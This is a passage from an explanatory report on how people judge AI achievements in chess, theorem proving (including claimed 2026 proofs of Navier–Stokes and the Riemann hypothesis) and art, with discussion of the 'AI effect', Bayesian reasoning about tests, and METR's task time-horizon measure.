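Hofstadter stayed sceptical of AI for another quarter of a century. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had put absurd questions to GPT-3, an early language model. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. He called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless". A year later, in an interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humans behind. He had never thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and GPT-4's answers made him think he had been naive. He still had little respect for its writing, and that July he criticised an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice, saying it was nothing like how he thinks or writes.

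### Theorem proving before language models

In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over the Christmas holiday. He meant the Logic Theorist, a program they had developed with Shaw to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from each theorem, looking for known results that implied it, and used rules of thumb to avoid most dead ends. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, one of them more elegantly than Whitehead and Russell had. When Russell was told about the program, he replied that he wished he had known of the possibility before he and Whitehead wasted ten years doing the work by hand.

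The logician Hao Wang soon showed that these theorems did not require such ingenuity. By 1960 his programs had used a fixed procedure to prove more than 200 theorems of this kind in a few minutes. Statements in this part of logic combine simple sentences with words like "and", "or" and "not". A statement built from five simple sentences has only 2⁵, or 32, combinations of true and false, so a machine can check them all. Neither his programs nor the earlier one could do anything outside formal logic.

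In 1996 a program called EQP answered a question that mathematicians had failed to answer. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter. The third is:

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The equation is easy to verify in Boolean algebra, because "neither x nor y" together with "y but not x" covers every case of "not x", and the negation of that is x. The hard part was showing that all the other laws follow from these three equations. EQP, which William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, used only the rules for manipulating equations. It combined equations to derive new ones for about eight days and found a proof. Gina Kolata wrote in the *New York Times* that people would have called the proof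 creative if a human had thought of it.

Mathematicians were already arguing about whether a proof that nobody understands is enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that he thought the unease over their proof came from a desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts that the theorem was true.

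### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

As late as September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a whole correct research paper. That July, the research institute Epoch AI had released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best system solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems, and it then solved the last one that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from somewhat different sets of problems, but the correction can explain at most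 a small part of the rise.

Unlike FrontierMath problems, which are written with known answers, the Navier–Stokes problem had no known answer. The problem is to determine whether the equations for a three-dimensional fluid can break down, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the equations can break down. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proposed example as a vortex that shrinks towards a point and reaches infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force pushes the fluid, as two of the four versions of the official problem allow.

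About 10,000 agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

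Lean's checker, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from stated rules and axioms. That still leaves some questions for people. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code run?
3. Does it prove the statement it claims to prove?
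4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first matters because a valid proof can prove something other than the intended claim. For example, if a file defined "smooth flow" in a way that no flow could satisfy, any claim about all smooth flows would be trivially true.

A proof that passes all four checks may still not support the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem was true, and the Lean code contained no sign of the mistake in the written argument.

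Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper states a bound that needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

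On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, mostly from the same unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. About 42% of the main results in the whole release have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which by the company's account number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds.

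The most famous result came from Anthropic. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they confirmed its statement of the hypothesis is identical to the one already in the library. Sutherland confirmed separately that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

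By the end of November outsiders had checked the main claims of the autumn to very different degrees:

| Result | Announced | What outsiders had checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | The Lean proof; many mathematicians believe the result | Whether the written proof is right |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Some manuscripts, with errors found | Most results without a Lean proof, and Buzzard's last two questions for many that have one |
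| Yang–Mills theory, existence | 26 October | Five physicists whom OpenAI chose matched the Lean statement to the problem | The unpublished written proof, and the second half of the prize problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Statement and proof, with several independent checkers | An explanation that people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Nothing reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

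Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* details the Yang–Mills result, which concerns equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced the second Navier–Stokes claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes the missing certificate. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

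Mathematicians mostly accepted the checked results but complained about how little they learned from them. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that he found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He and 24 other Fields medalists signed a statement about misaligned goals between AI companies and mathematicians. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said that the October release began a new era.

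After the Riemann proof, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Thurston had made much the same demand for explanation in 1994, so mathematicians did not invent it to avoid giving AI credit. The complaint may also soon stop applying. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December others had cut the proof to 300,000 lines and some Fields medallists were starting to understand it.

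The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau called the proof a great contribution but said in HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* that machines are still much better at solving problems than at posing them, and that posing them takes more creativity. To show that Yau had changed his criterion, a critic would need an earlier statement in which he treated solving problems as enough.

In March 2026, before the proof, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* cites the remark and adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. If it contains none, Tao will have been wrong about the problem, as Hofstadter was about chess.

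The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the result as an alarm. He said that people had named the hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does include it, in a story about a machine that turns the solar system into computers to settle the question. But the story is a warning about giving a machine an unlimited goal, and it doesn't imply that any machine able to prove the hypothesis must be dangerous.

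These systems can do more outside mathematics than EQP could, but it is hard to say how much more. Nobody outside OpenAI can try the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on other work. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude supplied key steps, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the approach. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

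### Art

People disagreed about what machine art would show long before there was much of it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could "write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions felt", so even a perfect sonnet would not meet his standard if the machine wrote it without feeling. Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction required only that critics value the music a machine composed, whether or not the machine felt anything.

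Others expected creative work to be automated late. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne listed creative intelligence among the main obstacles to automation. They estimated about a 4% chance that computers could take over the work of writers or fine artists within perhaps a decade or two.

Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program able to make music as Chopin and Bach did would have to wander the world on its own and feel every moment of it. In the 1990s the composer David Cope's program EMI, which recombined patterns from a composer's existing works, produced a mazurka in Chopin's style without any such experience. Hofstadter had someone play it to the staff of a leading music school alongside a little-known piece by Chopin, and most of the composers and theorists took the program's piece for the real one. Hofstadter was shaken,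 but took some comfort that EMI could only imitate existing styles. Requiring a program to create a new style is stricter than requiring it to fool experts, although his 1979 phrase about making music as Chopin and Bach did may already have included that requirement.

Image generators reached the public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the noise the network predicts at each step, guided by the user's description. In August 2022, Jason Allen won first prize in the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made in Midjourney. ChatGPT, released that November, wrote poems and stories on request.

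The later objections concern intention, authorship and originality. In January 2023 the songwriter Nick Cave responded to a lyric that ChatGPT had written in his style by saying that songs come from suffering and that data doesn't suffer. This is close to Jefferson's demand of 1949. Better lyrics would not answer his objection, because it concerns how the words were produced.

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art results from a great many choices. A writer makes roughly one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000, whereas someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100. The program must fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices or by imitating one writer. But the number of choices depends on the user. Chiang mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000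 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. By Chiang's standard, Miller's pictures may well be art, with Miller rather than the program as the artist.

American law draws a similar line. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register his picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts that Midjourney had made. In a 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be an author. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1884, when it ruled that copyright protected a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and light. These rulings decide who owns a picture without settling whether making it took intelligence.

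As for originality, three artists who sued the makers of image generators in January 2023 called Stable Diffusion a collage tool. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested for copying by generating 175 million images, concentrating on the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data. They found about a hundred near-copies. The program can reproduce its sources but rarely does, so "collage" describes most of its output poorly. A picture that isn't a copy can still be unoriginal, for example if it imitates a living illustrator's style.

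The image generators of 2022 could do little besides make pictures, and they often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. ChatGPT, by contrast, could write poems, translate text and write code. Someone who saw no artistic merit in its poems could still count them as evidence of breadth.

### The three cases compared

| | Chess | Theorem proving | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said beforehand | Shannon: success would force people to accept machine thought or narrow the word. Hofstadter: a program that beats anyone will be generally intelligent | Simon: the Logic Theorist is a thinking machine. Tao: a Riemann proof probably needs new mathematics or a new connection | Jefferson: art must come from feeling. Simon and Newell: critics must value the music |
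| What the machine did | Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching up to 200 million positions a second | From textbook logic in 1956 to the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and Millennium problems in 2026 | Imitated Chopin in the 1990s; made prize-winning pictures and readable verse from 2022 |
| Said afterwards | Hofstadter: chess can bypass deep thinking | Radziwiłł: the proof doesn't explain why. Yau: posing problems takes more creativity | Cave: data doesn't suffer. Chiang: too few choices |
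| Limits outside the task | Could do nothing else | EQP: everything else. Systems of 2026: broad but uneven, and partly closed to outside tests | Image generators: most other work. Language models: far fewer limits |
| Changed their own criterion | Hofstadter; Kasparov, in how he judged the machine | No clear case; Tao's expectation is still open | Hofstadter, in part, after EMI |
| Held different criteria all along | McCarthy and McDermott | Those who want a correct proof and those who, like Thurston, want understanding | Those who judge the work, and those who, like Jefferson and Cave, judge how it came about |

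## Why achieved capabilities are discounted, and when that is justified

Douglas Hofstadter stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence once he saw how Deep Blue played it. AI researchers had complained about such reversals long before Deep Blue, and they call the pattern the AI effect.

### The classic statements

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields take over AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

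The shortest version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom Hofstadter quoted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." These are different claims, since someone can stop calling a spelling checker AI without changing her mind about what counts as intelligence.

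Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, suggested that people discount a capability once they understand how it works. He told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical; we say, 'Oh, that's just a computation.'"

All three worked in AI or close to it, and none of them counted how often critics actually changed their minds. Critics as a group can also seem to change their criteria when no individual has. Suppose 100 sceptics each require one achievement before they will call a machine intelligent, and 25 of them name chess, 25 theorem proving, 25 art and 25 holding down a job. When a machine masters chess, the first 25 stop objecting. A journalist who then interviews the other 75 will hear nobody mention chess, and may conclude that sceptics have dropped an earlier standard. Some individuals do change their criteria, as Hofstadter did,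 and there are several possible reasons.

### Protecting what is special about people

The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested in 2004 that people want to keep a special role for humans. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of this idea at Stanford. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they began with 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten as distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division, with respondents rating humans as more capable on all 20 attributes but by much less on the shared ones.

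In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, a rise Monin called a "bump". Santoro and Monin repeated the result in further experiments, with about 5,100 participants across all five studies. In one of these experiments, they tested whether people were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In another, merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to raise the ratings.

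Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, but it differs from McCorduck's, in which people downgrade an ability once a machine has it. They expected to see this too, but participants who had read about AI still rated logic and language as highly as the others did. Santoro and Monin also asked what is essential to being human rather than what counts as intelligence. If participants took "essential" to mean "what sets humans apart", their answers were reasonable, because an attribute that machines share no longer sets humans apart from them.

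The two psychologists collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, according to their own account for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. Later research with other designs is mixed. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a newsletter by pilyoung describes a study in which people exposed to ChatGPT came to doubt that the human mind is unique even in its capacity to feel. If people always based human uniqueness on whatever machines lack, they should have been most confident about feeling. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that machines with social and emotional skills can lead people to see other humans as less human. The comparison favoured people when the machines had abilities unlike human ones. People therefore do want to keep humans special in some settings, but that desire doesn't reliably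 determine how they react to a capable machine.

### The same words under a different label

Experiments with labels can separate prejudice from criticism because they change only what people believe about a work's origin. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used 50 poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and 50 imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. They took the first five poems the program produced for each poet, without picking the best. Readers asked which poems were written by humans were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

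In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a press release from Nature Asia, one group believed a human had written the poems, another believed AI had, and a third knew nothing about the authors. The group that believed AI had written them gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever the real author was. The group that knew nothing about the authors preferred the AI's poems.

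That preference doesn't show that the AI's poems were better. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, points out that about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Porter and Machery themselves thought that readers liked the imitations partly because they were easier to understand. Davis found hardly an original thought or phrase in the 50 imitations, and one of them copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Almost all used the same few forms. A reader could identify about 88% of the poems correctly by attributing to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, every single couplet, and every poem in four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. Shakespeare is the poet this rule misattributes most, because it assigns his five real sonnets to ChatGPT. Davis bases his low opinion of the poems on features that anyone can check, so a bias against the AI label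 does not refute it.

In the largest set of labelling experiments, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found a persistent but small bias against writing labelled as involving AI. They ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In one experiment, readers' enjoyment of third-person stories averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale when they believed a person had written them and 4.77 when they believed ChatGPT had. The penalty also appeared when the researchers told some readers that AI had written five prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022. Ratings fell by just as much when readers were told that a person had written the story with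 AI's help.

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, Raj, Berg and Seamans, found no meaningful effect on short stories. A penalty of this size is easy to miss in a smaller sample.

Two of the 16 experiments, with about 900 people each, compared explanations for the penalty. The penalty disappeared when Raj and colleagues accounted for how authentic readers found the text, but not when they accounted for how threatened readers felt in their identity. This is evidence against the idea that people mark down AI's writing to protect their own status, although they may not notice or admit feeling threatened. Some evidence from visual art supports that idea. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* cites research by Millet's team in which people who firmly believed that only humans are creative were more likely to downgrade AI art.

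Caring about authenticity is sometimes reasonable. A person who finds out that a program wrote her love letter has good reason to value it less, even though the words are the same. But *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which some participants judged a text on qualities such as coherence and logic. They too marked it down for being AI-generated, although who wrote a text has no effect on its coherence. This is the clearest case of bias in these experiments. Still, a 6% penalty is far too small to explain why someone would deny that a machine's achievement shows any intelligence.

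### Methods that lose the name AI

Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI research, but they became ordinary features of scanners and telephones after programs got good at them. Nick Bostrom remarked in 2006 that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common enough. Researchers also sometimes avoided the name during the "AI winters", when funding collapsed and investors were wary of the term.

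In the 2020s, companies have had the opposite incentive and attach "AI" to as many products as they can. Whether a technology is called AI seems to depend a good deal on whether the label helps win sales and grants. This explains Hofstadter's version of Tesler's remark fairly well, but not Tesler's own, because what people call a technology is weak evidence of whether they think it is intelligent.

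Brooks suggests that people may find a method less impressive once they know how it works. But a system can be intelligent even if we understand its mechanism. An explanation of the method is a good reason to discount an achievement only if we learn from it that the method would work for little else.

### When a test turns out to be easy

Nobody values chess as a sign of general intelligence because moving wooden pieces is important. Chess was a proxy for a broad ability that is hard to observe. A proxy is useful only as long as systems without the broad ability rarely pass it. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much depends on this:

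P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) ÷ P(pass)

Here P(general | pass) is the probability that a system has general ability, given that it passed the test. P(general) is that probability before the test, and P(pass) is the probability that a system passes, whether it is general or narrow.

Suppose that 1% of systems are general and that a general system passes 90% of the time. Of 100,000 systems, 1,000 are then general and 99,000 narrow. The result depends on how often narrow systems pass:

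| | Narrow systems pass 0.1% of the time | Narrow systems pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Narrow systems that pass | 99 | 49,500 |
| Probability that a system that passed is general | 90% | 2% |

Someone who starts with the first estimate and then learns that the second is right should lower her probability from 90% to 2%. She has learned that the test is easier to pass without general ability than she thought, but she hasn't changed what she means by general ability or how much of it she requires. Before chess programs existed, everyone who played excellent chess could also hold a conversation and find the way home, so it was natural to assume that players with only narrow ability were rare.

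A test that no longer proves general ability can still help rule it out. Even if half of all narrow systems pass, failing the test lowers the probability that a system has general ability from 1% to 0.2%.

This defence of the sceptics has a weakness. A sceptic might conclude that a test must be easy because a machine passed it and machines are narrow. If she always reasons this way, no result could change her mind. Whether the reasoning is justified in a single case depends on how confident she was in the test beforehand.

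Suppose two observers both give a new system a 1% chance of being general. Anna thinks narrow systems pass the test either 0.1% or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Ben is 99% sure the figure is 0.1%. The system passes, and neither of them knows how. By Bayes' rule, Anna should now be 98% sure the test is easy and give the system only about a 3.5% chance of being general. She can honestly dismiss the result because she doubted the test beforehand. Ben should give the system a 60% chance of being general. If he instead says the test never meant much, he is moving the goalposts.

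Ben could still lower his opinion of the system to Anna's, or below it, if he learned more about how the system works. Hofstadter was in a similar position when he made his 1979 prediction about chess programs. By 1996 he knew how Deep Blue chose its moves and that it could do nothing else, which justified giving up the prediction.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's claim that most people in 1995, if they could see the AI of 2025, would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would, but they would be judging its fluency by their experience of human speakers alone. People in 2025 had spent three years with programs that could discuss the law fluently and also invent court cases. Their lower opinion of AI came partly from knowing more about the failures that fluent conversation can hide.

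### Why human difficulty misleads

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason why people choose proxies that turn out to be easy. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see, move and avoid danger for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people find it hard mainly because they are not yet good at it. People use the older skills without conscious effort, so they hardly notice having them. Brooks wrote that early AI researchers had identified intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists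 found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and not with tasks like telling a chair from a coffee cup.

Tests designed for people have the same gap. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can recognise a dog, because every candidate can. The exam needs to measure only the abilities people differ in. Examiners can't assume that a machine has the others, so a pass is weaker evidence of what a machine can do than of what a person can do.

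Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He calls it a statement about what AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and tasks that are hopeless for both. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will look opposed even if they are unrelated.

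Later progress supports Narayanan's doubt. By 2015 a vision program had outdone the estimated human level at classifying objects in pictures, and the best-known AI systems of the 2020s are good at language, which children learn to speak without lessons. Moravec's examples therefore predict poorly what machines will be unable to do. But the defence of the sceptics needs only the weaker claim that how hard a task is for humans is an unreliable guide, in either direction, to how hard it is for machines. Narayanan's objection does not refute that claim.

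### One system and many tests

It is easiest to explain away a test result when the system has passed only one test. Deep Blue's chess and EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture each had a narrow explanation, but they came from separate programs that used different methods. If a single system plays unfamiliar games, drafts contracts and proves theorems, a sceptic needs either a separate narrow explanation for each ability or one that covers them all.

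Suppose, as before, that 1% of systems are general, and that a general system passes any given test 90% of the time and a narrow one 50%. If test results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

| Result | Probability that the system is general |
|---|---|
| 1 pass | 2% |
| 5 passes | 16% |
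| 10 passes | 78% |
| 10 passes and 3 failures | 3% |

Passing ten tests is strong evidence, even if each pass alone is nearly worthless. But one failure offsets almost three passes, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether anyone counts the failures.

The case also depends on the tests being different from one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a narrow system has a single shortcut that gets it through all ten. The probability of general ability after ten passes then falls from 78% to about 3%, because that one shortcut could explain every pass. For language models, the obvious source of such a shortcut is training data. A model that has read thousands of old law exams, medical exams and school essays might pass new ones by recombining what it has read.

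This explanation accounted for much of the evidence in 2023 but accounts for less in 2026. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 were designed to resemble nothing in the training data, and a model can't find the proof of an open problem there because nobody had written one. If the models succeed by recombining known techniques, as a sceptic can still argue, and this is enough for contracts, new games and unsolved mathematics, then recombination is no longer a narrow method like Deep Blue's search. The sceptic has better evidence in the models' failures, such as Dwarkesh Patel's report that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job.

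### The opposite error

People also give machines too much credit. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come talk to it, the program swapped the pronouns and asked whether he had. Weizenbaum was dismayed to see users confide in it. He wrote that even a very brief session with such a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people.

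The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is called the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter gives the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, although it only displays a stored phrase. In terms of Bayes' rule, people who fall for the effect underestimate how often a system without understanding can produce a convincing reply, while biased sceptics overestimate it.

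Users can also unintentionally make the test easier for the program. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that some people tried to expose ELIZA as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. A conversation is weak evidence of a program's intelligence if the user avoids hard questions. Some of these users may have been playing along, in which case Weizenbaum was too quick to call them deluded.

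*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a survey of 975 people who rated AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. People may respond to a machine in conversation differently from how they rate machines in general, but believing that something is AI affects their response there too. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human. Someone might therefore confide in a chatbot she thinks is human and dismiss it once she learns it is AI.

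### Telling a good reason from a bias

Both errors are common, so accusing someone of bias resolves little by itself. It is more useful to look at what a particular critic has said and when.

| What to check | A sign of justified discounting | A sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| When the critic stated the next criterion | Before any machine met it | Only after a machine met the last one |
| What the critic knows about the method | How it works, and why it would fail elsewhere | Only that a machine used it |
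| Whether the objection predicts anything | It names tasks the system should fail | It fits any result |
| How the critic judges people | By the same standard | By a lower one, with no reason given |
| What happens when the label is hidden | The judgement stays the same | The judgement changes |

The signs in the table are not equally useful in every case. Hiding the label is a fair test of the claim that a machine's story is incoherent, but not of Nick Cave's complaint, which was about where songs come from. His objection is also not a prediction about what machines will be able to do. It can also be reasonable to hold machines and people to different standards. The driving examiner would be right to check whether a machine can recognise a dog, although she never asks human candidates to.

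A criterion stated late can still be a good one. Mathematicians may not have needed to say that they wanted an explanation as well as a proof until a computer gave them a proof of the four-colour theorem without an explanation. But a critic who adds a new requirement after every success, each time just before a system meets it, would pass the check on dates and still be avoiding the question. Critics can rule this out by saying in advance how many successes would be enough.

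Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set a pass mark of eight for their ten tasks. If a system manages eight and Marcus then says the tasks never meant much, anyone can point out that he helped set the test. The people who announced AGI in September 2026 will have to explain why the other tasks don't matter if a system manages only five.

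## How task time horizons are measured

A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is easier to relate to people's work than a benchmark score of 70%, which depends on how hard the questions are. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the measure in March, and METR's chart of horizons against release dates has since become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

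### From tasks to a curve

METR first collects tasks that have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 tasks. A person needs between 1 and 30 seconds for 66 of them, and at least eight hours for each of seven research tasks. The other 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a long HCAST task in which a programmer writes code to process payments and catch duplicates from different time zones and in different currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

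Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task. Each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

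METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours, where an ordinary average would give 5. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than an ordinary average would be affected. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

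These people know as little about the task beforehand as a new employee or a freelancer would, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours. A programmer who had maintained the same code for years would usually finish sooner.

Next, METR runs the model in a harness. Its staff first try the model on a small practice set to remove failures caused only by the setup, then run it six times on each task in the main set, limiting its time and the amount of text it may process. Finally, they fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a human.

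### The formula and an example

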